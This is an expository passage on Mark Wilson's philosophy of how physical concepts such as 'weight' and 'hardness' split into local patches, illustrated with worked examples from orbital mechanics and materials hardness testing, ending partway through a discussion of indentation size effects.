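# Concepts that split into local patches when extended to new physical conditions

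## Wilson's account of how words meet the world

Mark Wilson, an American philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, studies what happens to words for physical properties, such as "weight", "hard", "force" and "red", when people apply them in new circumstances. He argues that the use of many such words divides into regions, each reliable over a limited range of materials, scales or conditions, and that a word need not stand for the same property in all of them. Many philosophers have supposed that a competent speaker, who applies such a word to familiar things without hesitation, thereby knows which property it stands for everywhere, but Wilson argues that this is often false.

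Wilson was a doctoral student of Hilary Putnam at Harvard, and he took from Putnam the idea that the history of science is a good place to study how descriptive vocabularies evolve. His own puzzle went back to his first college physics course. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall that the course began with Newton's three laws and soon moved on to beads sliding along wires, and that he could not work out how the new material followed from the old. He thought some practical wisdom had to lie behind such an illogical procedure, and he has been looking for it ever since.

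Wilson developed this account over 35 years. His article "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) contains a thought experiment about islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. In *Wandering Significance* (2006), he worked out the general view through dozens of case studies, most of them from classical physics and engineering. The nine essays of *Physics Avoidance* (2017) extend it to the methods engineers and applied mathematicians use to model complicated materials.

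### The classical picture and semantic finality

Wilson's opponent is what he calls the classical picture. On this view each word has a fixed content, a competent speaker grasps that content, and the content ties the word to one property in the world. De Benedetto (2021), in *Taming conceptual wanderings*, picks out the commitments that Wilson finds most dangerous: that contents stay stable, that analysis can always refine an unclear concept into a clear one, and that the truth-values of what people say with the concept do not shift. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the founders of analytic philosophy, disagreed about how people acquire concepts but shared these assumptions. (Psychologists use the similar phrase "classical theory" for the claim that most concepts have definitions. That is a different claim.)

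The part of the picture that matters most for new physical conditions is semantic finality, the assumption that a word's present meaning already settles whether it applies in every future case. Someone who accepts it can admit that people make mistakes about strange objects or lack the evidence to decide, but still holds that there is a right answer, determined by what the word means now and what the object is like.

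Wilson replies with cases where no answer seems to follow. Whiting's review of *Wandering Significance* retells one of them, in which liquid water is cooled so carefully that it stiffens into a kind of glass instead of crystallising. Wilson doubts that the everyday notion of ice determines whether this glass is ice. Either answer would be compatible with the notion, although Whiting objects that a fixed content might settle the matter without any speaker knowing it.

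Other philosophers had rejected the classical picture before Wilson, but he thinks they went too far. W. V. Quine and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein located the meaning of a word in its use, and held that one can understand that use only together with the rest of the language. Wilson calls the result "hazy holism". It provides no way to describe how a particular word comes to track a particular physical property in a particular setting. He wants to keep that kind of description and make it local. He also grants, as De Benedetto stresses, that some concepts behave much as the classical picture describes, and that a concept may do so at one stage of its history but not at another. His account therefore does not predict that every word will split into local patches, and one has to examine each case to find out.

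### One word and three quantities

"Weight" is the simplest example that Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, draws from Wilson's book. When an astronaut with a mass of 70 kg stands on the ground, the Earth pulls on her with a force of 70 × 9.81, or about 687 newtons (N). A bathroom scale under her feet registers the same force and displays it as "70 kg". Gravity varies by only about half of one per cent over the Earth's surface, and bathroom floors do not accelerate, so anyone who knows her mass, the pull on her or the reading on the scale can work out the other two. People can therefore use "weight" for all three without causing confusion.

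In a space station 400 km up, the astronaut's mass is still 70 kg. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, which has grown from 6,371 km to 6,771 km, so the pull on her is 687 × (6,371/6,771)², or about 608 N. Yet a scale under her feet reads zero, because she, the scale and the station are all falling around the Earth together, so she doesn't press on it.

| Reading of "weight" | On the ground | In orbit at 400 km | What one may infer from it |
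|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 70 kg | 70 kg | How she responds to a push: 35 N speeds her up by 0.5 m/s every second, in either place |
| Pull of gravity | 687 N | 608 N | The path she follows: this pull bends her course into an orbit |
| Scale reading | 687 N | 0 N | The load on floors, chairs and leg bones, and the effort of lifting her |

Errors arise when someone takes a number from one row and draws an inference that belongs to another. "She is weightless" does not imply that gravity is absent, since without those 608 N she would move off in a straight line. It also does not imply that a colleague can stop her with a fingertip. If she drifts across the cabin at 2 m/s, stopping her in two seconds takes a steady force of 70 N, as it would on a frictionless floor on Earth. Similarly, "gravity pulls on her with 608 N" does not imply that her chair needs any strength.

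Two formulas connect the rows. Write *m* for her mass, *g*(*h*) for the strength of gravity at height *h*, and *a* for the downward acceleration of the floor. Then

pull of gravity = *m* × *g*(*h*)

scale reading = *m* × (*g*(*h*) − *a*)

On the ground *a* is zero, so the scale reading equals the gravitational pull. In a lift that accelerates downward at 2 m/s², the scale shows about 547 N, while the pull stays at 687 N. In orbit *a* equals *g*(*h*), about 8.69 m/s², and the scale shows zero. Height alone has little effect, since the scale would still show about 608 N on top of a motionless tower 400 km tall.

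Brandom thinks that simply calling "weight" ambiguous misses most of what is interesting. The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, but any two readings of "weight" share some inferences. For example, of two people in the same place, the one with more mass also undergoes the stronger pull. He borrows Wilson's image of an atlas whose sheets show the same Earth in different projections. A navigator with a compass wants the Mercator sheet, but someone comparing the areas of countries needs another, because areas measured on the Mercator sheet will be badly wrong.

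### Patches and facades

Wilson calls such a region of use a patch, meaning a limited range of circumstances in which a word has a settled reference and reliable rules of inference. De Benedetto, who rebuilds the account in a formal framework, distinguishes five parts in a patch. The everyday use of "weight" with a bathroom scale illustrates them.

- The vocabulary consists of the predicates, names and relations in use, with whatever logic and mathematics they need. Here that means "weighs", "heavier than", figures in kilograms and simple addition.
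- The domain is the portion of physical fact to which the vocabulary refers: people and parcels at rest near the Earth's surface, and how hard each presses on what holds it up.
- The reasoning tools are the inferences and constraints that are valid within the domain. Two 5 kg parcels weigh 10 kg together, and a shelf that is safe for 50 kg is safe for both.
- The boundaries restrict the contexts in which people may use the patch. Orbit lies outside them. So does an accelerating lift, and so does a swimming pool, where the water carries part of the load.
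- The translation rules govern what information may pass between this patch and its neighbours. An engineer who wants a mass for a collision calculation may take it from a scale on the ground, but must not take the zero from a scale in orbit. The two formulas above are translation rules in a tidy mathematical form.

A facade is a set of patches that share vocabulary and look from outside like one unified theory or concept. In Wilson's scheme, as De Benedetto presents it, facades play the role that philosophers usually give to scientific theories, but their parts are more loosely connected. No patch is the foundation for the others. Two patches may describe the same object in radically different ways, and the translation rules prevent contradiction by limiting what can be carried from one patch to the other.

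Facades come in several kinds. In an uneven facade, one word refers to different properties in different patches, as "force" does in mechanics. In a Stokes facade, named after an effect in optics, the word keeps the same reference, but some inferences stop being valid at a patch boundary. Wilson also describes quasi-attributes, such as hardness, where no single physical property corresponds to the word in all patches.

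The patches can also be arranged in different ways. The three readings of "weight" overlap, since all of them apply to the same astronaut at the same moment. In other cases, such as Brandom's example of "hard", the patches meet at their edges, and moving away from the middle of one patch, where its methods work best, can lead to a region where a neighbour's methods work better. This matters when extending a word, because only in the second arrangement does a gradual change of material lead from one patch into the next.

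### Why limited calculators need local descriptions

Wilson thinks more careful language would not remove these irregularities, and his reason concerns calculation.

De Benedetto illustrates the point with a cannonball. A 5 kg iron ball contains roughly 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Stating the position and velocity of each atom takes six numbers, so describing the whole ball takes more than 10²⁶, not counting the air. That is far too many for a gunner to measure or a computer to store. The gunner needs only six numbers, three for the position of the ball's centre and three for its velocity, or twelve if spin and orientation matter.

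The saving is possible because, at ordinary temperatures and under moderate forces, the iron atoms in the ball keep almost the same distances from one another, so the positions of a few determine the positions of the rest. Wilson calls this variable reduction, which means describing a complicated system with few quantities by exploiting regularities that hold only locally. When the ball shatters against a wall or melts in a furnace, the atoms no longer keep their distances, and the gunner's six numbers are no longer enough. Anyone who wants to keep talking about the ball has to find another small set of quantities, suited to whatever regularity holds for fragments or for liquid iron.

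People can handle only a few variables at once. A few variables are enough only where some regularity makes the others irrelevant, and such regularities fail as temperature, speed, size or material changes. Words that belong to these simplified descriptions therefore work only where the regularities hold. On this view, patch boundaries fall where a shortcut fails, and speakers do not choose where that is. Brandom reports that Wilson regards the need for such shortcuts as unavoidable in principle for creatures like us, who must describe a quantum world with words for things we can see and handle. This is a strong claim, and the cannonball example supports it rather well. Faster computers would move the boundaries, but no foreseeable improvement would let them handle 10²⁶ numbers.

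Variable reduction belongs to a wider family of methods that Wilson calls physics avoidance. Ryckman (2018), in a review of *Physics Avoidance*, explains that the term refers to the workarounds scientists and engineers use when calculations from first principles are intractable or unreliable, not to avoiding physics itself. The most elaborate of these workarounds is the multiscale model. To predict how granite responds to stress, modellers build several smaller models, each for the behaviour that dominates at one length scale, and pass results back and forth, using each model to correct errors in the others. The rules for passing results between scales, called homogenisation, are translation rules in the sense above, so no single vocabulary needs to cover all the scales.

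Wilson told Marshall that he was gratified to find such models after finishing his 2006 book, because they work out concretely what he had suggested more loosely about ordinary language. The models show that a set of local descriptions, none of them correct at every scale, can yield reliable predictions when someone coordinates them. Wilson conjectures that everyday speech works the same way, though the models do not establish this, and that ordinary speakers use "true" and "refers" to coordinate their descriptions. For example, we ask what becomes true of the whole rock if a microscopic piece of it recrystallises, and answer that the granite turns into gneiss.

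Wilson still calls himself a "stout scientific realist", in a phrase Ryckman quotes. He compares the patches of classical mechanics to the separate plates of a suit of armour. The patches work because they fit the quantum world beneath, as the plates fit the knight inside. A person who studied only the armour would find the layout of the plates baffling. Ryckman is not sure how strong this realism is, and Whiting suspects that Wilson is not entitled to it, because on Wilson's account correct claims in different patches may be inconsistent with each other.

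### Property dragging

Speakers extend patches, usually a little at a time, and Wilson thinks that they often fail to notice when this shifts a word from one physical property to another. He calls this unnoticed shift property dragging. According to Whiting, it happens when speakers use established procedures to apply a word to new cases. They believe that they are following precedent, but the word now tracks a different property.

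Two instruments show how this could happen to "weight". A spring balance responds to force. A beam balance, with the object in one pan and standard weights in the other, compares masses, because gravity acts on both pans alike. In a village market the two agree, so no trader has reason to ask which measures "real" weight. Suppose one group of settlers takes only spring balances to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, and another group takes only beam balances. For a 70 kg person, the spring balance shows about 11.6 kg and the beam balance shows 70 kg. Both groups still weigh people exactly as before, but without anyone deciding it, "weight" now follows gravitational force in the first group and mass in the second.

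Wilson does not regard such drift as a defect. He likes a remark attributed to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, that "our pencils often prove wiser than ourselves". Scientists extend a procedure because it gives good results, and they may misunderstand for decades why it does. In the interview with Marshall, he compares them to sailors who land in the Bahamas and believe they have reached India. The sailors have really landed and benefit from it, but their account of where they are needs correcting.

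### The aeroplane and the islanders

The lunar settlers differ in their instruments, but in Wilson's 1982 thought experiment only the order of events varies. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) describes an isolated people, the Druids, who live on an island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. They apply the word "ave" to these creatures, and believe that all aves are living things and that everything that flies is an ave. Their use of the word favours the meanings "bird" and "flying thing" equally, since on the island both apply to exactly the same things.

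One day an islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead. It flies, so he calls it an ave without hesitation. Later he watches one land, sees that it is a machine, and concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen the aeroplane parked on the ground, he would have said that it was not an ave, because it is plainly not alive. When he saw it take off, he would have concluded that some things fly without being aves.

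In the two versions, Edwin reaches opposite verdicts about the same machine, each time sure that he is using "ave" as he always has. Nothing in his earlier use of the word shows that either verdict is a mistake. This is path dependence, in which the verdict on a new case depends on which familiar cases the word was extended from. If the word's meaning had already settled the matter, as semantic finality requires, one of the two Edwins would be misusing his own language, and it is hard to say which. Brandom offers an explanation of why the classical picture seems so natural afterwards. Once a community has settled on a use, its members overlook the other uses they might have adopted and believe they were committed to this one all along.

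According to Jackman, Wilson suggested that before the aeroplane came, "ave" partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. This analysis uses the philosopher Hartry Field's idea of partial reference. On this analysis, a sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. So "Some aves are tasty" was true, "Aves are found only on this island" was false, and "All aves lay eggs" had no truth-value, because it is true of birds but not of flying things in general. The arrival of the aeroplane changed the word's meaning by removing one of the two interpretations.

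Jackman instead thinks that later usage helps to fix what a word meant earlier. On his view, in the history where Edwin first sees the aeroplane in the air, "ave" meant "flying thing" from the start, even though nothing had yet settled it. The two proposals differ in how they describe the past, but they have the same consequence for new conditions. An observer who knew everything about the islanders' speech up to that morning might still have been unable to say whether an aeroplane was an ave.

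The island example is contrived to balance the evidence, but Jackman also supplies a case from actual science. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a visibly different type in what is now Zimbabwe. The two were later found to interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade gradually into each other, so they are races of one species. Jackman argues that if the naturalists had explored the Zambezi before going further south, they would probably have followed Grant's zebra down through East Africa, noting the gradual change, and the name would now cover the whole species. Nobody can test this, but the example doesn't require perfectly balanced beliefs, only that people coined a name in one place and then happened to explore other places in a particular order.

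### How widely the account applies

Wilson's best cases come from engineering and applied physics, and Brandom thinks the most serious question of method is whether patches also occur elsewhere. They may be peculiar to those subjects, which use smooth equations to describe a world of atoms. Or every descriptive word may have them, and engineers have merely studied a few words closely enough to find them. Brandom places a third possibility between these, in which an ordinary word develops patches when people demand more precision from it or apply it at the fringes of its normal range.

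In his remarks to Marshall, Wilson leans towards the more general view. He says that colour words depend on arrangements just as complicated as those in science, and that he concentrated on science because applied mathematicians had already worked out how the arrangements function there. But he also says that it is a mistake to want a general theory of concepts, because adaptation follows different patterns even in subjects that look alike. On this view, one cannot infer how "hard" or "red" will behave from how "weight" behaves, and has to examine the materials, instruments and history of each word separately.

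## Hardness in metals, minerals and rubber

In *Wandering Significance*, Wilson spends about twenty pages on the word "hardness". Engineers measure hardness with many different instruments, even though it seems to be one simple property and anybody can tell that a steel spoon is harder than a rubber band. Brandom describes it as something like resistance to penetration. Testers might press a weight on a sample, squeeze it, strike it, scratch it, cut it or rub it, and the results do not always agree. Squeezing suits rubbers and plastics, scratching suits ceramics, and striking suits metals. The tests differ partly because the materials differ and partly because people want to know different things. A shaft maker worries about dents, while a gasket maker wants rubber that gives way enough to close a gap.

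### What each test does to the material

In the oldest hardness test, one body counts as harder than another if it can scratch it. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Scratch hardness testing*, the French naturalist Réaumur used this criterion before Friedrich Mohs built the first scale of minerals on it. Mohs's scale runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and each mineral scratches those below it. The numbers are ranks, so a mineral at 8 is not twice as hard as one at 4. Geberich, Ballarini and Molinari (2015), in *Toward demystifying the Mohs Hardness Scale*, write that schools everywhere teach the scale although nobody has a persuasive physical explanation of why one mineral ranks above the next.

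Steelmakers measure permanent dents instead. Hutchings, in *The contributions of David Tabor to the science of indentation hardness*, dates the modern method to 1900, when Brinell, the technical manager of a Swedish ironworks, pressed a hard ball into a flat metal surface, removed the load and measured the width of the dent. The Brinell number is the load divided by the curved area of the dent:

HB = 2*F* / (π*D*² × [1 − √(1 − (*d*/*D*)²)])

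Here *F* is the load in kilograms-force (kgf), and *D* and *d* are the diameters of the ball and the dent in millimetres. A 10 mm ball under 3,000 kgf that leaves a dent 4.27 mm across gives a hardness of about 199.

The Vickers test, which dates from 1922, replaces the ball with a diamond pyramid on a square base, with an angle of 136° between opposite faces. The dent looks like a small square from above. If its diagonal is *d*, its four sloping sides have a total area of *d*²/(2 sin 68°), and dividing the load by that area gives

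HV = 1.8544 *F*/*d*²

A load of 10 kgf that leaves a diagonal of 0.305 mm therefore gives 18.544/0.0930, or about 199.

Brinell noticed that a steel's hardness number also predicts its tensile strength, the stress at which a bar of the steel pulls apart. Multiplying the number by 0.346 gives the strength in kgf/mm², so a steel at 199 has a tensile strength of about 69 kgf/mm², or 675 megapascals (MPa). Engineers relied on the rule for nearly half a century without knowing why it held, and in 1934 the metallurgist O'Neill still called the reason "somewhat obscure". The physicist David Tabor explained it in 1948. The metal under the indenter has to flow, but the surrounding metal confines it, so the pressure needed is about three times the yield stress, the stress at which a bar of the same metal begins to deform permanently. In the Vickers example, the load presses on a square of area *d*²/2,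 so the pressure is about 2,110 MPa and the yield stress about 700 MPa. For metals, then, indentation hardness is close to being yield stress in another form. This history fits Wilson's remark that scientists may misunderstand for decades why a procedure works.

Rubber needs a different instrument. A durometer, as Intertronics (2013), a supplier of adhesives, explains, measures how far a given force pushes an indenter into the material. On the Shore A scale, which serves for soft rubbers, a spring presses a blunt steel tip that projects 2.5 mm from the foot of the instrument. If the tip sinks to a depth *h*, the reading is

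Shore A = 100 × (1 − *h*/2.5 mm)

A rubber reads 60 if the tip sinks 1 mm into it. The operator takes the reading while the tip is still pressing, and the reading depends mainly on the rubber's Young's modulus, the stress needed to produce a given elastic stretch.

Intertronics gives "resistance to permanent indentation" as one definition of hardness just before introducing the durometer. Missouri S&T's *Introduction to Hardness Testing*, written for a laboratory class that tests both metals and polymers, gives almost the same definition. But a durometer leaves hardly any permanent dent in rubber. The definition fits the tests for metals, and people still repeat it when they use an instrument that responds to another property, which is a nearly pure case of property dragging.

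Rebound tests drop or fire a small hammer at the sample and record how it comes back. Albert Shore, whose name the durometer scales carry, also built the scleroscope, in which a diamond-tipped hammer fell 10 inches down a glass-fronted tube. Its scale compared the rebound with the one expected from hardened steel, and Quality Magazine describes the reading as technically a measure of elasticity. The newer Leeb test compares speeds:

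HL = 1000 × rebound speed / impact speed

Hutchings attributes the rebound to elastic recovery, in which the dent made by the hammer partly springs back and throws the hammer up. For a given hammer and speed, the share of energy returned is proportional to *P*^(5/4)/*E*, where *P* is the pressure needed to dent the sample and *E* is the combined stiffness of the sample and hammer tip. A Leeb number therefore depends on both resistance to denting, which governs the Vickers test, and stiffness, which governs the durometer.

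| Test | What the operator records | What the number mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mohs | Which of two bodies marks the other | Resistance to ploughing and chipping |
| Brinell, Vickers | Size of the dent after unloading | Yield stress |
| Shore durometer | Depth of the tip under load | Young's modulus |
| Scleroscope, Leeb | Height or speed of the rebound | Yield stress and stiffness together |

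### A pyramid in rubber and a durometer on lead

The Vickers formula uses the diagonal measured after unloading to estimate the size of the contact under load. This works for metals because a dent in metal becomes shallower on unloading but hardly changes in width, as Tabor and his colleagues confirmed for conical indenters. In rubber, the width recovers too. If a 10 kgf load left a faint mark with a diagonal of 0.045 mm, the formula would give 18.544/0.002025, or about 9,160, which is above the 9,000 listed for diamond in SSAB's *Properties of abrasives*, a steelmaker's guide to wear. A mark of 0.01 mm would give 185,000, and complete recovery would mean dividing by zero.

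If the operator could measure the same contact under load, elastic theory predicts that a soft rubber with a Young's modulus of 3 MPa would show a pressure corresponding to a Vickers number of about 0.07. The same pyramid in the same rubber thus gives a number near zero if the contact is measured under load, but a number larger than diamond's if it is measured after the load is removed.

The durometer fails less dramatically on metals. Its spring delivers at most about 8 newtons through a tip 0.79 mm across, a pressure of some 16 MPa. That is too little to dent even lead, so lead, steel and glass all read close to 100. The reading correctly shows that the tip does not sink into any of them, but users cannot tell from it that the scale has reached its limit, or distinguish lead, which a fingernail can mark, from steel, which can cut lead.

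### Rankings that reverse

Quartz and pyrite (iron disulphide, or "fool's gold") are a harder case for the view that these failures come from using the wrong tool and that tests used properly would agree. Both are brittle minerals, and mineralogists use both scratching and indentation on them.

Handbooks of mineralogy place pyrite at 6 to 6.5 on the Mohs scale and quartz at 7, so quartz scratches pyrite. Yet pyrite has the higher reported Vickers numbers. Craig and Vaughan (2022), in *Quantitative Methods*, report 1,604 to 2,759 for pyrite, while SSAB's table lists quartz at 1,070. These figures come from different measurements, and Vickers numbers for minerals are sensitive to technique. According to Craig and Vaughan, reducing the load from 100 to 15 grams-force raises the number by about 24 per cent for minerals in quartz's range, and cutting and polishing a specimen can raise it by 5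 to 30 per cent. Pyrite's lowest figure would fall to 1,294 if corrected for the load effect, or to 1,234 if corrected for the largest polishing effect. It would fall below 1,070 only if both corrections were applied to pyrite and none to quartz. Pyrite's higher Vickers hardness is therefore probably real, but the same laboratory would have to test both minerals in the same way to settle the question.

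Craig and Vaughan expect such differences in principle. They say that polishing, scratching and indenting give very similar results for a series of minerals, but that the order can differ in detail because the tests deform the material differently. An experiment by Tabor's group suggests how indenting and scratching might differ. When the group pressed a pyramid into rock salt, which is brittle, the salt flowed without cracking, and they attributed this to the pressure squeezing it from all sides. A scratching point drags along the surface, where the material ahead of it has room to chip. A mineral could therefore resist flow under an indenter better than quartz does, but chip more easily when scratched.

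Abrasion produces another reversal. *Effect of hardness on three very different forms of wear* describes tests on materials from aluminium, at 80 HV, to tungsten carbide, at 1,700 HV, in which first a rubber wheel and then a steel wheel rubbed dry sand against the samples. Under the rubber wheel, tool steels and white cast irons that contain coarse carbide particles lasted longer than more uniform materials of comparable hardness. Under the steel wheel, the materials with mixed structures did poorly, even though their Vickers hardness had not changed and the test was still abrasion by sand.

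The rebound formula implies another case, which is calculated rather than measured. Aluminium is about a third as stiff as steel, so a dent in it stores more elastic energy. A tungsten carbide ball should rebound about 30 per cent faster from an aluminium alloy at 150 HV than from a steel at 200 HV. The aluminium would therefore rank as harder on the Leeb scale, even though the steel is harder on the Vickers scale.

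Even a single test can rank two metals in opposite orders at different loads. The German engineer Eugen Meyer found in 1908 that the load on a ball and the diameter of its dent are related by *F* = *kdⁿ*. The exponent *n* is 2 for a fully hardened metal and larger for a metal that hardens as the ball deforms it. The mean pressure under the ball is therefore proportional to *F*^((*n*−2)/*n*). In a constructed example, soft metal A has *n* = 2.5 and a pressure of 80 kgf/mm² under a load of 500 kgf, while fully hardened metal B has *n* = 2 and a pressure of 90 kgf/mm² under the same load. At 1,500 kgf, the pressure for A rises to about 100 kgf/mm², while the pressure for B stays at 90. O'Neill concluded that a Brinell number is a single point on a curve.

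### Why no single order agrees with every test

The scratch test ranks quartz above pyrite, and the Vickers test reverses that order, so no single ordering of materials by hardness can agree with every test.

A full cycle would be more striking still. In a cycle, A is harder than B by the test best suited to those two, B is harder than C by another test, and C is harder than A by a third. There seems to be no documented cycle of this kind. One can construct a case with three imaginary materials, P, Q and R:

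| | By scratching | By permanent dent | By rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | P | Q | R |
| Middle | Q | R | P |
| Softest | R | P | Q |

Each column gives a consistent order. But P ranks above Q on two of the three tests, Q above R on two, and R above P on two, so majority rule would not produce an overall order. Averaging the scores would produce one, but it would depend on the weight given to each test, and the materials do not determine those weights.

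A weaker general definition is still possible, in which A is harder than B if it ranks higher on every suitable test. This relation is consistent and covers most everyday comparisons, such as steel with lead or diamond with chalk, which may be why "hardness" seems to name one property. However, it does not rank quartz against pyrite, and it depends on which tests count as suitable. If the Vickers test counted as suitable for rubber, even "steel is harder than rubber" would fail. People therefore have to know where each test works before they can define hardness by agreement among tests.

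### Materials between two patches

The patches for "hardness" overlap at their edges, and Brandom traces path dependence to this overlap. One investigator starts with brittle substances and extends the methods that work for them, while another does the same starting with malleable ones. Both sets of methods apply to an intermediate sample, but they can give different results for its hardness.

Plastics lie in such a region, and Tabor tested them with methods used for metals. Hutchings reports that Tabor and a colleague made Vickers indentations in polyethylene, PMMA (acrylic glass) and PTFE (used in non-stick pans), and used them to estimate yield pressures, as one would for steel. Tabor and another colleague later showed that a range of polymers obey Meyer's law. Someone used to testing rubber would more naturally use a durometer to measure how far the tip sinks into the same plastics under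 load.

Suppose plastic X has a Young's modulus of 3,000 MPa and a yield stress of 50 MPa, while plastic Y has a modulus of 2,200 MPa and a yield stress of 80 MPa, all ordinary figures for rigid plastics. Two laboratories can disagree about which is harder even if each follows its own precedents faithfully. One starts from the methods used for metals, examines the dents left after unloading, finds larger ones in X, and reports that Y is harder. The other starts from the methods used for rubber, presses lightly with a blunt tip, finds that it sinks further into Y, and reports that X is harder.

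The two laboratories can exchange all their data and still disagree about which sample is harder. This differs from the aeroplane case, where the islanders had seen different things at first and one might hope that more information would have settled their question. Both laboratories would accept that X is stiffer and that Y is more resistant to permanent deformation, and no further measurement would decide which of these facts the word "harder" refers to. Brandom therefore says that there need be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder.

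### Hardness as a quasi-attribute

De Benedetto names hardness as the striking example of a quasi-attribute, which Wilson also calls a ghost property. The word "hardness" corresponds to yield stress in steel, Young's modulus in rubber, and resistance to ploughing and chipping in minerals.

People who test materials have long suspected that hardness is not a single property. In 1925 Tuckerman, of the US National Bureau of Standards, described the prevailing idea of hardness as "a hazily conceived conglomeration or aggregate of properties". Scientific American's *What is Hardness?* (1943) observed that people build testers and then define hardness by the testers' methods, though one would expect the definition to come first. A teaching page from Kiel University says that hardness has no unique definition, only recipes for measuring it. Krefeld and Bowman, in *Hardness scales*, call the scales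 "arbitrarily defined measures" of resistance to indentation, scratching, wear and more.

The choice of a ball or a pyramid is a convention, but both reveal yield stress, a physical property that predicts how strong a steel bar will be. Calling the numbers "arbitrary" therefore goes too far if that suggests they measure nothing. Only the further property that all the tests seem to measure in common is illusory. Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, defends "hardness" on similar grounds against philosophers who would remove such words from science. He thinks that a concept with several local uses is legitimate if the techniques give reliable results, the materials in each domain are alike, and the property helps to describe, classify or explain their behaviour. The durometer meets these conditions on rubber, but the Vickers pyramid does not, because its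 results on rubber are unreliable.

Milkov (2010), in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, objects that linguists had already dealt with words of this sort. Fish goes putrid, butter rancid and eggs addled, and a word's meaning is fixed by the words used with it. On this view, "hard" has one sense beside "rubber" and another beside "steel". This works for many sentences, but it gives little help with comparisons across materials, such as "this plastic is harder than that rubber", and none with a new material, whose name has not yet been used with other words.

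### Naming the test and converting the number

In practice, engineers rarely report a hardness number alone. They write "60 Shore A", or "199 HV 10", which specifies the Vickers test and a load of 10 kgf. *Hardness testing and hardness testing methods*, by the testing-machine maker ZwickRoell, lists separate international standards for Rockwell, Brinell, Knoop, Vickers and Leeb tests. Craig and Vaughan insist that the load must accompany every Vickers number, and mention a loading time of 15 seconds that the Commission on Ore Mineralogy has approved. Fixing these details lets two laboratories check each other's results without deciding what hardness really is.

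The reply succeeds, and Wilson has no reason to reject it. From a label such as "HV 10", a reader can identify which patch a number belongs to and so which inferences it supports. Some philosophers would go further and say that each test defines its own concept. But labelling the numbers does not make them measures of a single property, and a manufacturer cannot use the labels to decide which test to choose for a new material. The labels are also lost when somebody writes only that one material is harder than another.

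Conversion tables are meant to link the labels, and they are useful within one family of materials. Heating and quenching a given steel changes its yield stress a great deal but its Young's modulus hardly at all. Vickers, Brinell and Leeb numbers then all rise and fall with one variable, and this variable reduction lets a table match them. Portable testers depend on it. Polymer Service Merseburg's *Mobile Hardness Measurement* describes a spring-loaded hammer that strikes the surface with 4.9 joules, after which the user converts the size of the dent into a Brinell value. Across families, Young's modulus varies too, and the numbers no longer match one to one. Makers of Leeb testers therefore supply separate conversions for steel and aluminium.

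A formula from Young and Millman (1964), which Craig and Vaughan reproduce, attempts a wider conversion between the Mohs and Vickers scales:

log HV = 2.5 log Mohs + 1.00

This is the same as HV = 10 × Mohs^2.5. Set beside SSAB's figures and the range for pyrite, it gives the following.

| Mineral | Mohs | HV from the formula | HV reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldspar | 6 | 882 | 725 |
| Pyrite | 6–6.5 | 882–1,077 | 1,604–2,759 |
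| Quartz | 7 | 1,296 | 1,070 |
| Corundum | 9 | 2,430 | 1,860 |
| Diamond | 10 | 3,162 | 9,000 |

The formula overestimates the Vickers hardness of feldspar, quartz and corundum by 20 to 30 per cent, which is good enough for a rough guess, but it underestimates that of diamond by a factor of almost three. Using it to convert Vickers numbers back to the Mohs scale puts pyrite at 7.6 or more and quartz at 6.5, which wrongly implies that pyrite scratches quartz. Better constants would not fix this, because any formula in which Mohs hardness always rises with Vickers hardness must put pyrite above quartz.

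## Hardness at very small scales and in materials that rival diamond

Steelmakers and toolmakers adopted the Vickers pyramid to test samples much softer than diamond, with dents wide enough to measure under a microscope. Researchers now also press diamond tips a few hundred nanometres into coatings and thin films, and use them to test new materials that may be as hard as the tip itself. In both cases they still calculate hardness by dividing a load by an area, and the results are often surprisingly high.

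### Finding the area of a dent too small to see

A dent 200 nanometres (nm) deep is less than 2 micrometres (µm) across, too small for an optical microscope to measure well. A nanoindenter therefore records load and depth continuously while it pushes the tip in and pulls it out. The standard method for inferring the contact area from this record dates from 1992. The tip is usually a Berkovich indenter, a three-sided pyramid, because three faces can meet at a point, whereas four tend to meet in a short edge.

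The calculation starts from the first moments of unloading. The permanent part of the dent stays where it is, so only elastic recovery pushes the tip upward, and the slope *S* of the load–depth curve gives the stiffness of the contact. At the maximum load *F* the tip has travelled to a depth *h*(max), but the surface around it has bent downward without touching it. The depth of actual contact, *h*(c), is therefore smaller:

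*h*(c) = *h*(max) − 0.75 *F*/*S*

area = 24.5 × *h*(c)²

hardness = *F*/area

The factor 0.75 depends on the shape of the tip, and 24.5 holds for a perfectly sharp Berkovich pyramid. If a load of 10 millinewtons (mN) drives the tip 300 nm into a piece of glass, and the curve initially falls by 0.081 mN per nanometre, the contact depth is 300 − 93, or 207 nm. The area is then about 1.05 µm², and the hardness is 9.5 gigapascals (GPa). Using the full 300 nm would give 4.5 GPa.

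The slope and the area together also give the combined stiffness of the sample and tip, about 70 GPa in this example. One curve therefore gives separate values for resistance to permanent denting and for elastic stiffness. Because the area used is the contact area under load, soft rubber does not get a higher hardness value than diamond.

The method can overestimate the hardness of soft metals, because they can pile up around the tip and make the real contact area larger than the calculated one. Real tips are also blunt, with a radius of 100 to 200 nm, so operators have to calibrate the contact area against a material of known stiffness.

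### Why shallow dents give higher numbers

In crystals, hardness measured with a pyramid rises as the dent shrinks. Feng, Budiman and colleagues (2009) note in *Indentation Size Effects in Single Crystal Copper* that many nanoindentation studies have found this size effect. One might expect the same hardness at every depth, because a pyramid's dent keeps the same shape as it deepens, unlike that of a Brinell ball.

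Nix and Gao (1998), in *Indentation Size Effects in Crystalline Materials*, explain this by dislocations, the line defects whose movement lets one layer of atoms slip over another. To form the sloping side of a dent, a crystal needs dislocations at regular intervals, each of which lowers the surface by one atomic step *b*, about 0.256 nm in copper. A dent twice as deep is also twice as wide. It needs four times the total length of dislocation line, but it spreads that length through eight times the volume of metal. Halving the depth therefore doubles the density of these extra dislocations. For a cone whose side makes an angle θ with the original surface, their density is

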